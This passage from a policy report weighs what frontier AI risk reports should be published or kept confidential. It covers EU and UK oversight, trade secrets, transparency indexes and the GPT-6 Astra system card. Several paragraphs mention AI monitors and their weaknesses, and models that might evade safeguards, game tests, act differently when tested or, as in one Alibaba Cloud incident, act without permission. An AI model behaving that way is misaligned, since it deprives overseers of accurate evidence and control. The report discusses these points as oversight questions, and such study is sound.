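What developers may ask the institute to withhold is less clear. The institute depends on them for access and handles their confidential information, so they probably have some say over what it publishes. The reports on Mythos 5 show that the institute can publish serious criticism of a developer's model. But the institute was partly explaining its own mistake and had a strong interest in doing so openly, so the reports do not show that it could publish an ordinary test result over a developer's objection.

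### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), relaying reporting by the *Financial Times*, writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. US organisations did receive the model for vetting.

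Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. The British government replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that others feared American developers were becoming more protectionist.

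A likely explanation emerged later that month, when *Politico* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them (relayed by Kelly, 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*). The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

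If that is correct, it probably applied to Mythos 5.1 as well, although neither company has confirmed it. The policy may not exclude the institute completely. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra in early September, around the time of its release, perhaps because the American review had already finished. But a tester that has to wait for another government may receive a model too late to influence its release.

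There is no public evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute for reporting on Mythos 5, though the timing also raises that suspicion. The request from Washington is a simpler explanation. The episode did not silence the institute, which published its most critical findings on 23 October, more than seven weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

### What can a regulator publish that a voluntary tester cannot?

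Suppose a government tester repeats the earlier cyberattack test with better tools, and the model breaks into 30 of the 50 practice networks instead of 18. The developer's system card still gives only the 6% success rate.

Under the US framework, officials could tell the developer the result, but classification or nondisclosure terms could keep it from the public. The British institute could publish the result if its agreement allowed. The developer might then withhold its next model, so the institute would have to weigh the value of publishing against the loss of future tests.

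The AI Office could worry less about losing access, because it can demand the transcripts and fine a provider that refuses. But Article 78 would restrict it from publishing the developer's confidential information, even if its officials thought outside researchers could make good use of it. The office could still warn the public about a serious danger.

Legal power has not yet led to more disclosure. The Commission has published only the gist of the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about escaped models. By contrast, the British institute published an investigation of its own incident. Independent evaluators invited by OpenAI published their own investigation within about six weeks of the Hugging Face hack.

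A regulator's main advantage is that a developer cannot lawfully refuse it at another government's request. An informal White House request would not release a signatory of the EU Code from its commitment to deliver a Model Report. But the AI Office might have received nothing about Mythos 5.1 at its launch, because Anthropic had offered the model only to American organisations, and the duty to deliver a report when a model is released on the EU market would not yet have applied.

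## What reasons are given for confidentiality, and how strong are they?

Developers and authorities give five main reasons for confidentiality. They argue that publication could reveal trade secrets, help people misuse a model, help competitors move faster, make developers less frank, or disrupt an investigation. Each reason justifies withholding only part of a risk report. The case for secrecy is strongest for unfixed weaknesses in safeguards, and weakest for a company's thresholds and its reasons for releasing a model.

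### Trade secrets

EU law sets three conditions for a trade secret. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), the information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. According to an overview by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, the information must also have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

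Some parts of a Model Report clearly meet all three conditions, such as details of which training methods work, newly discovered scaling laws and plans for the next six months. A developer may spend years finding out which training methods work, and a rival that read the answer could skip the failed experiments. A court cannot make such information secret again after it is published.

Test results fit the definition of a trade secret less well. According to WIPO, lawful ways to learn a trade secret include independent discovery and studying or testing a publicly available product. Once a model is on the market, anyone can measure how often it breaks into practice networks, although they cannot switch off its refusals as the developer did. A developer might still argue that a bad result has commercial value as a secret because customers would leave if they knew, and the Directive's recitals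 do mention harm to a company's financial interests. But that reading would be a poor rule for documents about public danger, because it would give the worst results the strongest claim to secrecy.

The Directive also has exceptions. Article 5 covers free expression, the exposure of misconduct, disclosures by workers to their representatives, and the protection of a legitimate interest recognised by law. Article 1 is more important for risk reports because it leaves in place any law that requires companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest, or that allows authorities to disclose information they hold. The Directive therefore protects developers from theft and leaks, but it does not stop lawmakers from requiring them to publish more.

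A company's claim that something is a trade secret also does not settle whether it must be disclosed. Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight* discusses the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a credit-scoring company refused to explain its automated decision to the person affected. The Court held that an authority or court must weigh the secret against the person's right of access, case by case. The judgment concerns people's rights over their own data, so it would not entitle a researcher to a Model Report.

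Trade secrets are a reason to limit publication, but a much weaker reason to withhold anything from the AI Office. Gauci is right that showing a document to a regulator is very different from publishing it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also concludes that companies can give governments sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government keeps it secure. Article 78 limits what authorities may request but gives companies no veto, so Gauci goes too far in arguing that companies can keep documents from regulators by merely asserting confidentiality.

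### Misuse

An attacker needs to find only one gap in a safeguard, and a report that described which requests get past a filter would save attackers the search. An account of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could be just as useful to them, because getting the most out of a model takes skill and many attempts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the general problem the "transparency-security trade-off", in which openness allows accountability and collaboration, but secrecy protects against people who would use the information to cause harm.

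*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that misaligned models could also use such information to evade safeguards. Developers train models on public text, so a detailed description of how a company monitors its models could end up in the training data for later models.

Critics reply that secrecy also hides weaknesses from people who would help to fix them. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, an outside evaluator who spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which the companies then strengthened. Because all these testers worked with the companies' permission, their success is a good reason to show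 the details to skilled outsiders, but little evidence for or against publishing them.

A better reply is that only a small part of a report contains dangerous details. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations. Descriptions of alignment practices generally do not expose a specific vulnerability. Even for safeguards, the risk depends largely on how much detail is published. Reporting that a filter misses 2% of dangerous requests, for example, would help critics judge the filter without showing attackers which requests to try.

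How long the danger lasts also varies. Details of a gap in a filter are sensitive until the developer closes it, and perhaps longer if the same trick works on other companies' models. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the developer about 90 days to fix them before publishing. That may be too short if the fix requires retraining a model, and nobody can force people who have downloaded an open model to update it. Methods for getting knowledge about biological weapons out of a model could remain dangerous indefinitely, so setting a fixed date for publishing them would be a mistake.

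### Acceleration

Some developers argue that evidence of fast progress could help others progress faster. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting most of the evidence that evaluators found most informative in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In its strongest form, the argument is about safety as well as profit. If the evidence showed which uses of AI speed up research most, competitors could copy them, and everyone would have less time to make the resulting models safe.

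Disclosure could also help a rival state catch up. Cotra (2026), who works at METR and favours openness, writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that letting everyone see all AI research would make it much easier to govern, but would destroy enormously valuable intellectual property and erase much of the United States' lead over China.

Rivals can catch up without risk reports, however. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes how overseas laboratories have kept pace by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. They often collect these outputs through networks of fraudulent accounts. Redacting a report may therefore achieve little while this route remains open. Anthropic also says that its new defences have cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. If they continue to work, rivals will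 have more to gain from written information, and this objection to redaction will weaken.

The case for confidentiality also depends on whether a document reveals how fast a developer is progressing or how it does so. Anthropic let METR publish its finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal research could push competitors to do the same. News of the faster rate could have a similar effect. The redactions presumably hide how Anthropic achieved this rate more than the rate itself. That distinction seems sensible, but outsiders cannot check how Anthropic applied it.

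Openness can speed up safety work too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that competitors learn about each other's work mainly through public documents, because sharing details privately is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at AI companies study rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas on alignment training and monitoring, but these documents often contain too little detail to help much. A developer that withholds its monitoring methods to avoid helping competitors may therefore leave those competitors with less safe models.

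The same redaction serves the public interest in slowing a race between AI developers and the company's interest in winning it, so the two are hard to separate. One way to tell them apart is by how a developer treats readers who are not competitors. In a letter to a British House of Commons committee dated 4 December 2026, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to supply the unredacted METR report (White, 2026). White called the redacted material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

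The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a case against publishing the material did not rule out showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Because Members of Parliament do not train frontier models, concern about acceleration would justify refusing this second request only if Anthropic thought the committee might leak the report.

### Candour

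Supervisors need to hear about doubts and near misses as well as finished results, but an engineer who expects journalists and opposing lawyers to read a report will probably write it more defensively. The Commission relied on a similar argument about trust when it refused to release X's risk assessment. Charnock and colleagues add that a company under pressure to publish what it finds may prefer to investigate less thoroughly.

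Some developers make confidentiality a condition of sharing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which the developer "aims" to give governments test results and mitigation plans if a model poses a serious risk, provided that confidentiality is adequate. The study gave this promise half marks because its wording was vague. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to let evaluators work inside the company if there are limits on what the evaluators publish.

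Some evidence suggests that a developer is franker in private. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

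Supporters of confidentiality can rightly say that the private version told METR about the doubt it needed to know about, but critics can rightly object that the public version was more confident on exactly the point that mattered. The difference came to light only because an outsider read both versions.

Confidentiality does not guarantee frankness, though. When METR sent companies a questionnaire about the risk of losing control of their models, the companies could redact anything they did not want published. Lawyers and communications staff still looked at the answers, and METR received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response".

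Publication also does not always prevent frankness. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was pleasantly surprised that Anthropic's August report volunteered alarming information, with the caveat that he was assuming it had not left out the worst. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another embarrassing disclosure. Anthropic also had its own model search internal messages, documents and code for anything the draft had misrepresented, omitted or redacted too heavily. This check was useful but not independent, a limitation noted in the model's own output.

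#### What aviation does differently

Aviation has the best-known example of confidential safety reporting. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics use it to report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days, except for accidents and crimes.

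The FAA ran an earlier version of the programme itself, then handed the reports to NASA so that people would not have to report their mistakes to the body that could punish them. People have since submitted well over a million reports. We don't know how many they would have filed without protection, but the total makes it hard to dismiss the need for candour as a mere excuse for confidentiality.

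The comparison with aviation works well for an employee of an AI developer who wants to report a near miss. It is much weaker for a Model Report, which a company writes with legal advice and sends to an authority that can fine it. Keeping the report from the public does not remove the risk of a fine, which is the company's main reason for caution. Aviation also publishes what happened and hides who reported it, while under the AI rules the public usually knows who the developers are but cannot read their reports. Publishing the reports without names would do little to hide the developers, because there are so few at the frontier.

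Confidential reporting also exists alongside public accident investigations. After an airline crash, US investigators publish a report that names the airline and the aircraft. They keep the cockpit voice recording confidential but can release a transcript of the relevant parts. An authority could treat a serious AI incident the same way, publishing the chain of events while keeping interviews and raw files confidential.

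#### What the Baumeister judgment allows supervisors to withhold

Financial supervision is closer to AI regulation, because companies must give sensitive information to an authority that can punish them. The leading EU case is *Bundesanstalt für Finanzdienstleistungsaufsicht v Ewald Baumeister*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2018. Baumeister had lost money in Phoenix, a German investment firm that turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. He asked the financial supervisor for audit reports, internal documents and correspondence about the firm, and the supervisor refused.

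The Court accepted the argument for candour, saying that supervision works only if firms and authorities can trust that confidential information will, in principle, stay confidential. Otherwise, it said, the information might not flow smoothly. It relied on the law's purpose and an earlier judgment rather than on evidence of how firms behave. The judgment shows how much weight EU law gives to candour, but not how much information a supervisor would lose by publishing more.

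The Court also held that not everything in a supervisor's file is confidential. Information is confidential only if it is not public and its disclosure would probably harm the company that supplied it, other people, or the system of supervision. The authority must judge this when it considers a request, regardless of how it classified the information when it was received.

Business secrets that are at least five years old normally lose their protection, unless a company shows that they are still an essential part of its commercial position or someone else's. This rule does not cover information that is confidential for other reasons, such as the supervisor's methods and strategy.

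Under the judgment, once information meets both conditions, the supervisor may release it only in the exceptional cases listed in the financial directive, and national governments are still free to protect the entire file. The Court left the German court to decide whether Baumeister could have his documents. A court in Frankfurt had first ordered the supervisor to release some of them ten years earlier.

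It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends to AI. The Court was interpreting a law on financial markets, and Article 78 has its own wording. *Handle with Care?* (2019), a comment on the case, argues that the ruling has implications beyond finance. The five-year rule should transfer most easily, because the Court took it from a competition case. Article 78 also protects interests much like those in *Baumeister*, namely business secrets and effective supervision.

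Five years is a long time in AI, though. A report that turned five in December 2026 would describe a model from before ChatGPT. Applicants don't have to accept five years as a minimum, because the Court said that the passage of time normally affects whether information is still confidential. The company has to explain why a secret still matters once it is more than five years old, but even before then the authority has to consider whether the secret has lost its value. Secrets about a model that its developer replaced after eight months often will have lost theirs.

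Bank supervisors also publish some results while keeping the rest of their files confidential. The European Banking Authority, for example, publishes each bank's stress test results by name, even though a bad result can worry investors. Banks cannot refuse to supply the information, which limits how much publication can reduce their candour. The comparison is weaker for the Model Report, because developers supply it under a voluntary code.

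### An open investigation

Investigators have good reasons to keep their questions and suspicions confidential. If the AI Office published them, a company could rehearse its answers, others could learn what to hide, and employees might hesitate to come forward. Publicity could also harm a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong.

These concerns apply mainly to documents that investigators write or collect during the investigation. A developer already knows what its own Model Report contains, so publishing the report would not warn it of anything. Other witnesses might adjust their accounts after reading it, but officials would need to explain why that was likely in a particular case. X had to publish a redacted risk assessment while the Commission was still investigating the company, so EU lawmakers evidently thought an investigation could proceed despite this much disclosure.

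This reason for secrecy should also end with the investigation, but under the Commission's rules that may mean waiting for the last appeal. A hospital that uses a model cannot wait several years to learn about a serious flaw. It would make more sense to release each document once its release would no longer harm the investigation, for example after investigators have interviewed the relevant witnesses.

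The authority's methods may need protection for longer, as the Court recognised in *Baumeister*. If the AI Office always read certain kinds of transcript first, publishing that fact would help developers prepare for inspections until the practice changed.

### Which parts of a risk report need protection?

A typical risk report contains some passages that could be published on the day of release and others that should stay confidential for years. The table sorts six common parts by the reasons for confidentiality that apply to them.

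| Part of the report | Main reasons for secrecy | How long they last | What could be public at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Acceleration, for tests of AI research; otherwise weak | Usually until the model's release | Scores, number of attempts, scoring rule |
| Methods | Misuse and trade secrets | Months to years; indefinitely for some weapons tests | General design and how hard testers tried |
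| Thresholds | Almost none | Not applicable | Full text |
| Safeguard details | Misuse | Until the developer fixes the weakness, or longer if it affects other models | Types of safeguard and overall failure rates |
| Security measures | Misuse, especially theft of the model | As long as the measure is in use | Security standard and result of any outside check |
| Management decisions | Candour; trade secrets for future plans; sometimes an investigation | Until the decision for final reasons; longer for internal debate | Who decided, and why |

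Thresholds are the easiest part of a risk document to publish. Competitors can learn little from them about how to train a model, and a developer that keeps a threshold secret can change it after seeing the results. California already requires large developers to publish their thresholds, subject to redaction, so it is hard to justify keeping them secret elsewhere.

Methods need more care, mainly because publishing them could spoil the tests rather than help attackers. If a developer published its 50 practice networks, later models could learn the solutions from the internet, and the test would no longer measure their ability. Cotra already finds it hard to tell whether training has taught models to game tests of alignment. The developer could publish a few retired networks as examples and keep the rest secret while it still uses them.

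Charnock and colleagues identify four disclosures about internal models that they think offer large benefits at little risk: which worrying behaviours a company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the work on its training systems is reviewed by human experts. Three of the four concern safeguards or management, which companies often treat as sensitive. A company can describe these in general terms without revealing how to evade a particular monitor.

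A developer could object that harmless details become sensitive when combined. For example, the computing power used for a model, its energy consumption and the length of its training run might together reveal how efficient the developer's data centres are. That is a good reason to check the whole report before publishing it, but the developer should be able to say which combination it is worried about.

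Management decisions are the hardest to sort. Employees should be able to argue against a release without expecting their messages to be published, and a company that published every internal objection would soon receive fewer objections. The final justification is different, because the company writes it to persuade an authority that the risk is acceptable. In the cyberattack example, the developer could keep the staff's argument about half-finished break-ins confidential and still publish the scoring rule they agreed on, the finding that the model broke into 18 networks, and the company's reasons for considering that result safe enough.

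## What can outside researchers check from the published record?

Outside researchers can check how much a developer discloses, whether its documents are consistent, and how a released model behaves. They can rarely check whether a risk is as low as the developer says, because the published record usually lacks some of the methods, comparisons or reasons behind that conclusion. Most of these gaps come from developers' own choices, and some come from the confidentiality rules that bind authorities.

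### How public scrutiny works

A developer knows its model better than anyone else, but it also profits from a favourable test result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify". Governments should draw on the industry's expertise and require companies to publish information, but also make sure independent parties can check safety claims and risk assessments. The report also recommends legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers.

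This argument supports independent checks, which a small group could do in private. Publication has the further benefit of letting people check a claim without being chosen by the developer or an authority.

Publication lets more people find errors in a test. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and sent each company its draft scores. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 indicators, and scores rose by almost ten points. Some of that rise may reflect new disclosures, but the draft scores clearly needed checking by people who knew the facts. A developer's test of its own model likewise needs checking by outsiders. In the earlier cyberattack example, a reader with the full results could have pointed out what the 6% figure left out.

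Publication also lets outside researchers compare developers with each other and compare versions of one developer's promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The reviewers could see this because the companies had published their Frameworks. If the companies had given the documents only to an authority, they could have changed their pledges without the public noticing.

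Replication requires more detail than comparison does. The British AI Security Institute could recreate Mythos 5's attack in simulation because it had run the original test. Someone without the code, instructions and model version would have had to guess the test conditions, so a different result might have meant only that they guessed wrong.

Developers and testers can also learn from others' failures. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers discussed an incident in which an Alibaba Cloud model acted without permission, and credited the company with addressing it properly. Any company that builds AI agents can now check them for similar behaviour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a system for reporting such incidents, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every harm. California now has a reporting system, but competitors will learn from it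 only what the state includes in its anonymised annual report.

Buyers, courts and legislators need evidence selected by someone other than the developer. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compares 39 models for use in German public administration. The researchers work for Bundesdruckerei, a state-owned technology company, and say that public bodies often choose a model because of media coverage or its country of origin. Their benchmark scores answer quality, energy use and the provider's transparency, though a benchmark can only score what providers disclose.

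Courts need publication less because they can order a company to produce documents, but someone must first know enough to sue. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI removed safeguards from ChatGPT over time. A public history of those safeguards would let other families, and the company's defenders, check the allegation without waiting for a trial. Legislators have already used public comparisons; according to Wan and colleagues, the 2023 first edition of their index influenced the AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models.

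### How much do developers disclose?

The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December 2025, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its practices and its flagship model. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The largest American developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one.

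The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but the criteria changed so much that the scores are hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents the result as an apparent sharp fall in transparency, while noting the change. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. The researchers also made several indicators stricter and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. They received reports from seven companies instead of 14, and had to search for public information about the other six themselves.

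Small declines, such as Anthropic's five points or Google's six, could therefore reflect the new criteria alone. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is harder to explain that way. Some companies also stopped disclosing specific information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. It is safest to conclude that disclosure is low and that some companies have become more secretive, but the size of the overall decline is uncertain.

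For risk documents, the individual indicators are more informative than the total:

| Information about the flagship model | Companies that disclosed it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
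| Code and instructions for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |

Companies publish capability results because they help sell a model, whereas risk results can help someone sue the company. The last row matters because a model may have seen a test's questions during training. A high score could then reflect memory rather than ability, and readers cannot tell which.

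The index measures disclosure, so a high score is little evidence of safety. A company with a reckless risk threshold earns the same point for publishing it as a company with a cautious one. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business, but IBM's Granite models are far from the frontier. IBM estimates that one of them cost about $10 million to build. Such a model gives a company fewer secrets worth copying and fewer dangerous abilities to describe, so IBM's example is stronger evidence that frontier companies could disclose energy use and data sources than that they could disclose tests for biological weapons.

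### Can outsiders grade safety from public documents?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, tries to grade safety itself in its *AI Safety Index*. It says the index should make companies' practices "visible and comparable" and so put pressure on their reputations. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence available by 3 June. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas.

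| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D | F |
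| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | D- | F |

Four companies did worse than in the winter 2025 edition and only Meta did better. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the results as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system has begun to erode before governments have created a durable alternative. The weakened pledges support that interpretation better than the grades do, because a change in a published pledge is a fact and doesn't depend on the panel's judgment as a grade does.

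A company can disclose a lot and still score poorly on safety. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers its preparations for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers had enough information to conclude that its plans were inadequate. They could say little about DeepSeek or Mistral because there was so little to read.

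The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so its panel often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety. The panel must also assume that official reports are true. A company would therefore receive a bad grade if it kept excellent safeguards secret, and might receive a good one if it described safeguards it did not have. The panel could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's questionnaire.

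The panel's own work is also hard to check, because each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Readers can use the published scores to correct one small error, though. A passage in the full report gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, so the scorecard's C is right.

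### What is missing from system cards?

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed the documentation of five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face model cards. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A researcher comparing the cards must first work out which sections cover the same subject.

They then had three language models judge the public documentation of 50 models by voting on whether it covered each topic in detail, mentioned it or left it out. The largest gaps concerned deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety. The leading developers scored around 80%, while most providers scored below 60%.

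One of those leading developers was xAI, which scored 14 out of 100 in the transparency index and failed the safety index. Its documents may have improved in the meantime, since the studies looked at different models, but the measures also differ. Mamirov and colleagues reward a document for covering a topic in detail, even if a test it describes was badly designed, so a document can score highly for completeness despite serious gaps in the evidence.

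One such gap is a missing baseline, without which readers cannot tell how much a model adds to the danger. Suppose that 60% of volunteers who use a model can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. That figure is alarming if only 10% of similar volunteers succeed with an ordinary search engine, but reassuring if 58% do. Researchers call an experiment that compares the two groups a human uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute reports that no company had conducted one for the flagship models in its 2026 index. These trials take time and need many participants, so they are difficult for companies that release a new model every few months.

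Developers also often don't publish the reasons for their choices. One reviewer complained that they define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not discuss how they choose which risks to test. Although readers can check the tests in a system card, they cannot check an unmentioned decision to leave one out.

Outside evaluations fill some of these gaps, though developers often control what gets published. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared companies' arrangements with the requirements of the Code of Practice. OpenAI let evaluators publish freely about independent tests of released models, but they needed its approval to publish work done before release under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI also had final control over how that work was described in its system cards. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish their findings after the company had reviewed and possibly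 redacted them. Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators, and its own staff rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports.

A reader of a system card sees only the findings that remain after the company's review. These arrangements do not prove that anyone suppressed a bad result. OpenAI, for instance, showed evaluators its summaries so they could check the facts, and METR published its full report on GPT-5.

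### How could someone test OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra?

The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much a reader can learn from a fairly frank document. Martino Lena analysed the card in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (November 2026) and criticised it for presenting value judgments as if they were technical choices.

Her first example is how testers count refusals. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses during a capability test, the testers cannot tell whether it could have answered. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 57% if the testers leave them out. A developer with a danger threshold of 60% could therefore place the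 model above or below the threshold, depending on how refusals are counted.

The choice is cautious, because OpenAI would rather overestimate a dangerous ability than miss one. Martino Lena accepts that it is defensible and that OpenAI partly disclosed it, but she argues that no experiment can show which error is worse. That depends on how much harm each error would do, and people outside the company might reasonably disagree with OpenAI's judgment. She is right, but a reader who has the scoring rule and the number of refusals can still recalculate the score under a different rule.

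Her second example is a claim that a risk is acceptable. Models such as Astra write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of deception or harmful plans. According to Martino Lena, the card reports that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway. It treated the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability.

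To test this claim, a reader needs to know how often harmful behaviour goes unnoticed. If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses 10% of these cases, then 100 cases in ten million tasks go unnoticed. If the monitor gets worse and misses 40%, the number rises to 400, and the model would have to misbehave a quarter as often to bring it back to 100. The table lists the evidence needed and what part of it is public, according to Martino Lena's account of the card.

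| Evidence needed | What is public | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| How much worse monitoring became | That it became harder and less reliable | The full set of transcripts that OpenAI monitored |
| How often the model misbehaves | The released model, which anyone can test | Records of its use inside OpenAI and by most customers |
| Whether the monitor catches the worst cases | OpenAI's judgment that alignment is the main safeguard | The transcripts of cases that the monitor missed |
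| When OpenAI would stop | Its promise to accept no further loss | Internal discussion of what would count as a further loss |
| Whether a safer option existed | The decision to release the model | Records of the alternatives that staff considered |

Outsiders can run thousands of their own tests on Astra, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The rate that matters is how often Astra misbehaves in ordinary use, which only OpenAI can study across its customers. Even OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's reasoning to discover misbehaviour, so when monitoring gets worse, the evidence that the model is well aligned gets weaker too. OpenAI may have had other good evidence of alignment, but readers would need to see it to judge whether alignment could make up for weaker monitoring.

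The AI Office can check more than outside researchers can, because OpenAI's Model Report should contain the full justification and the Office can ask for the evidence behind it.

Martino Lena's third example is Anthropic's decision not to let the British AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. It is a less convincing example of corporate discretion, because the White House may have asked Anthropic to wait. But it illustrates her wider concern that outsiders often cannot tell what kind of reason led to a decision. She wants the AI Office to maintain a public taxonomy of such choices.

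### Do developers already publish enough?

Developers can fairly reply that they publish far more than the law requires. The AI Act requires them to publish only a summary of each model's training content. California requires large developers to publish a Framework and, for each new model, a transparency report, but the report only has to summarise their risk assessments. Neither law specifically required OpenAI to explain how it counted refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish specifications of how their models should behave, and Anthropic also publishes its system prompts. For the 2024 transparency index, companies published new information on an average of almost 17 indicators each.

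Developers that disclose more also attract criticism that less open ones avoid. Martino Lena could criticise OpenAI's treatment of refusals and monitoring because OpenAI had described both. If every disclosure leads to bad press, a company's lawyers will have a good argument for a shorter system card. Critics can reduce this problem by crediting disclosure separately from safety, as the Future of Life Institute does with its grades for information sharing.

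AI has made long documents much less work to read. This weakens another reply, that more pages need not mean better scrutiny because few people have time to read hundreds of pages about each new model and a long document can hide an important admission. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year to produce. Wan and colleagues built a search agent using Claude 4, a 2025 model, and tried it on the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average per company, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators, and missed information that the team had found on eight. The *AI Transparency Atlas* scored 50 models automatically for less than $3 in total.

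These tools still need supervision, because the search agent also returned material that only looked relevant, and experts had to filter it out. An agent also cannot find a number that the developer left out. For the cyberattack test, one more line giving the number of networks, the number of attempts and the scoring rule would be more useful than 50 more pages about the company's commitment to security. The reply is therefore a good argument against judging developers by the length of their documents, but a poor one for withholding the few details that a reader needs.

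### Which gaps does official confidentiality cause?

Asking whether the developer could publish the missing information itself helps show who is responsible for a gap. Article 78 of the AI Act does not bind developers, so it would not stop OpenAI from publishing its own Model Report for Astra.

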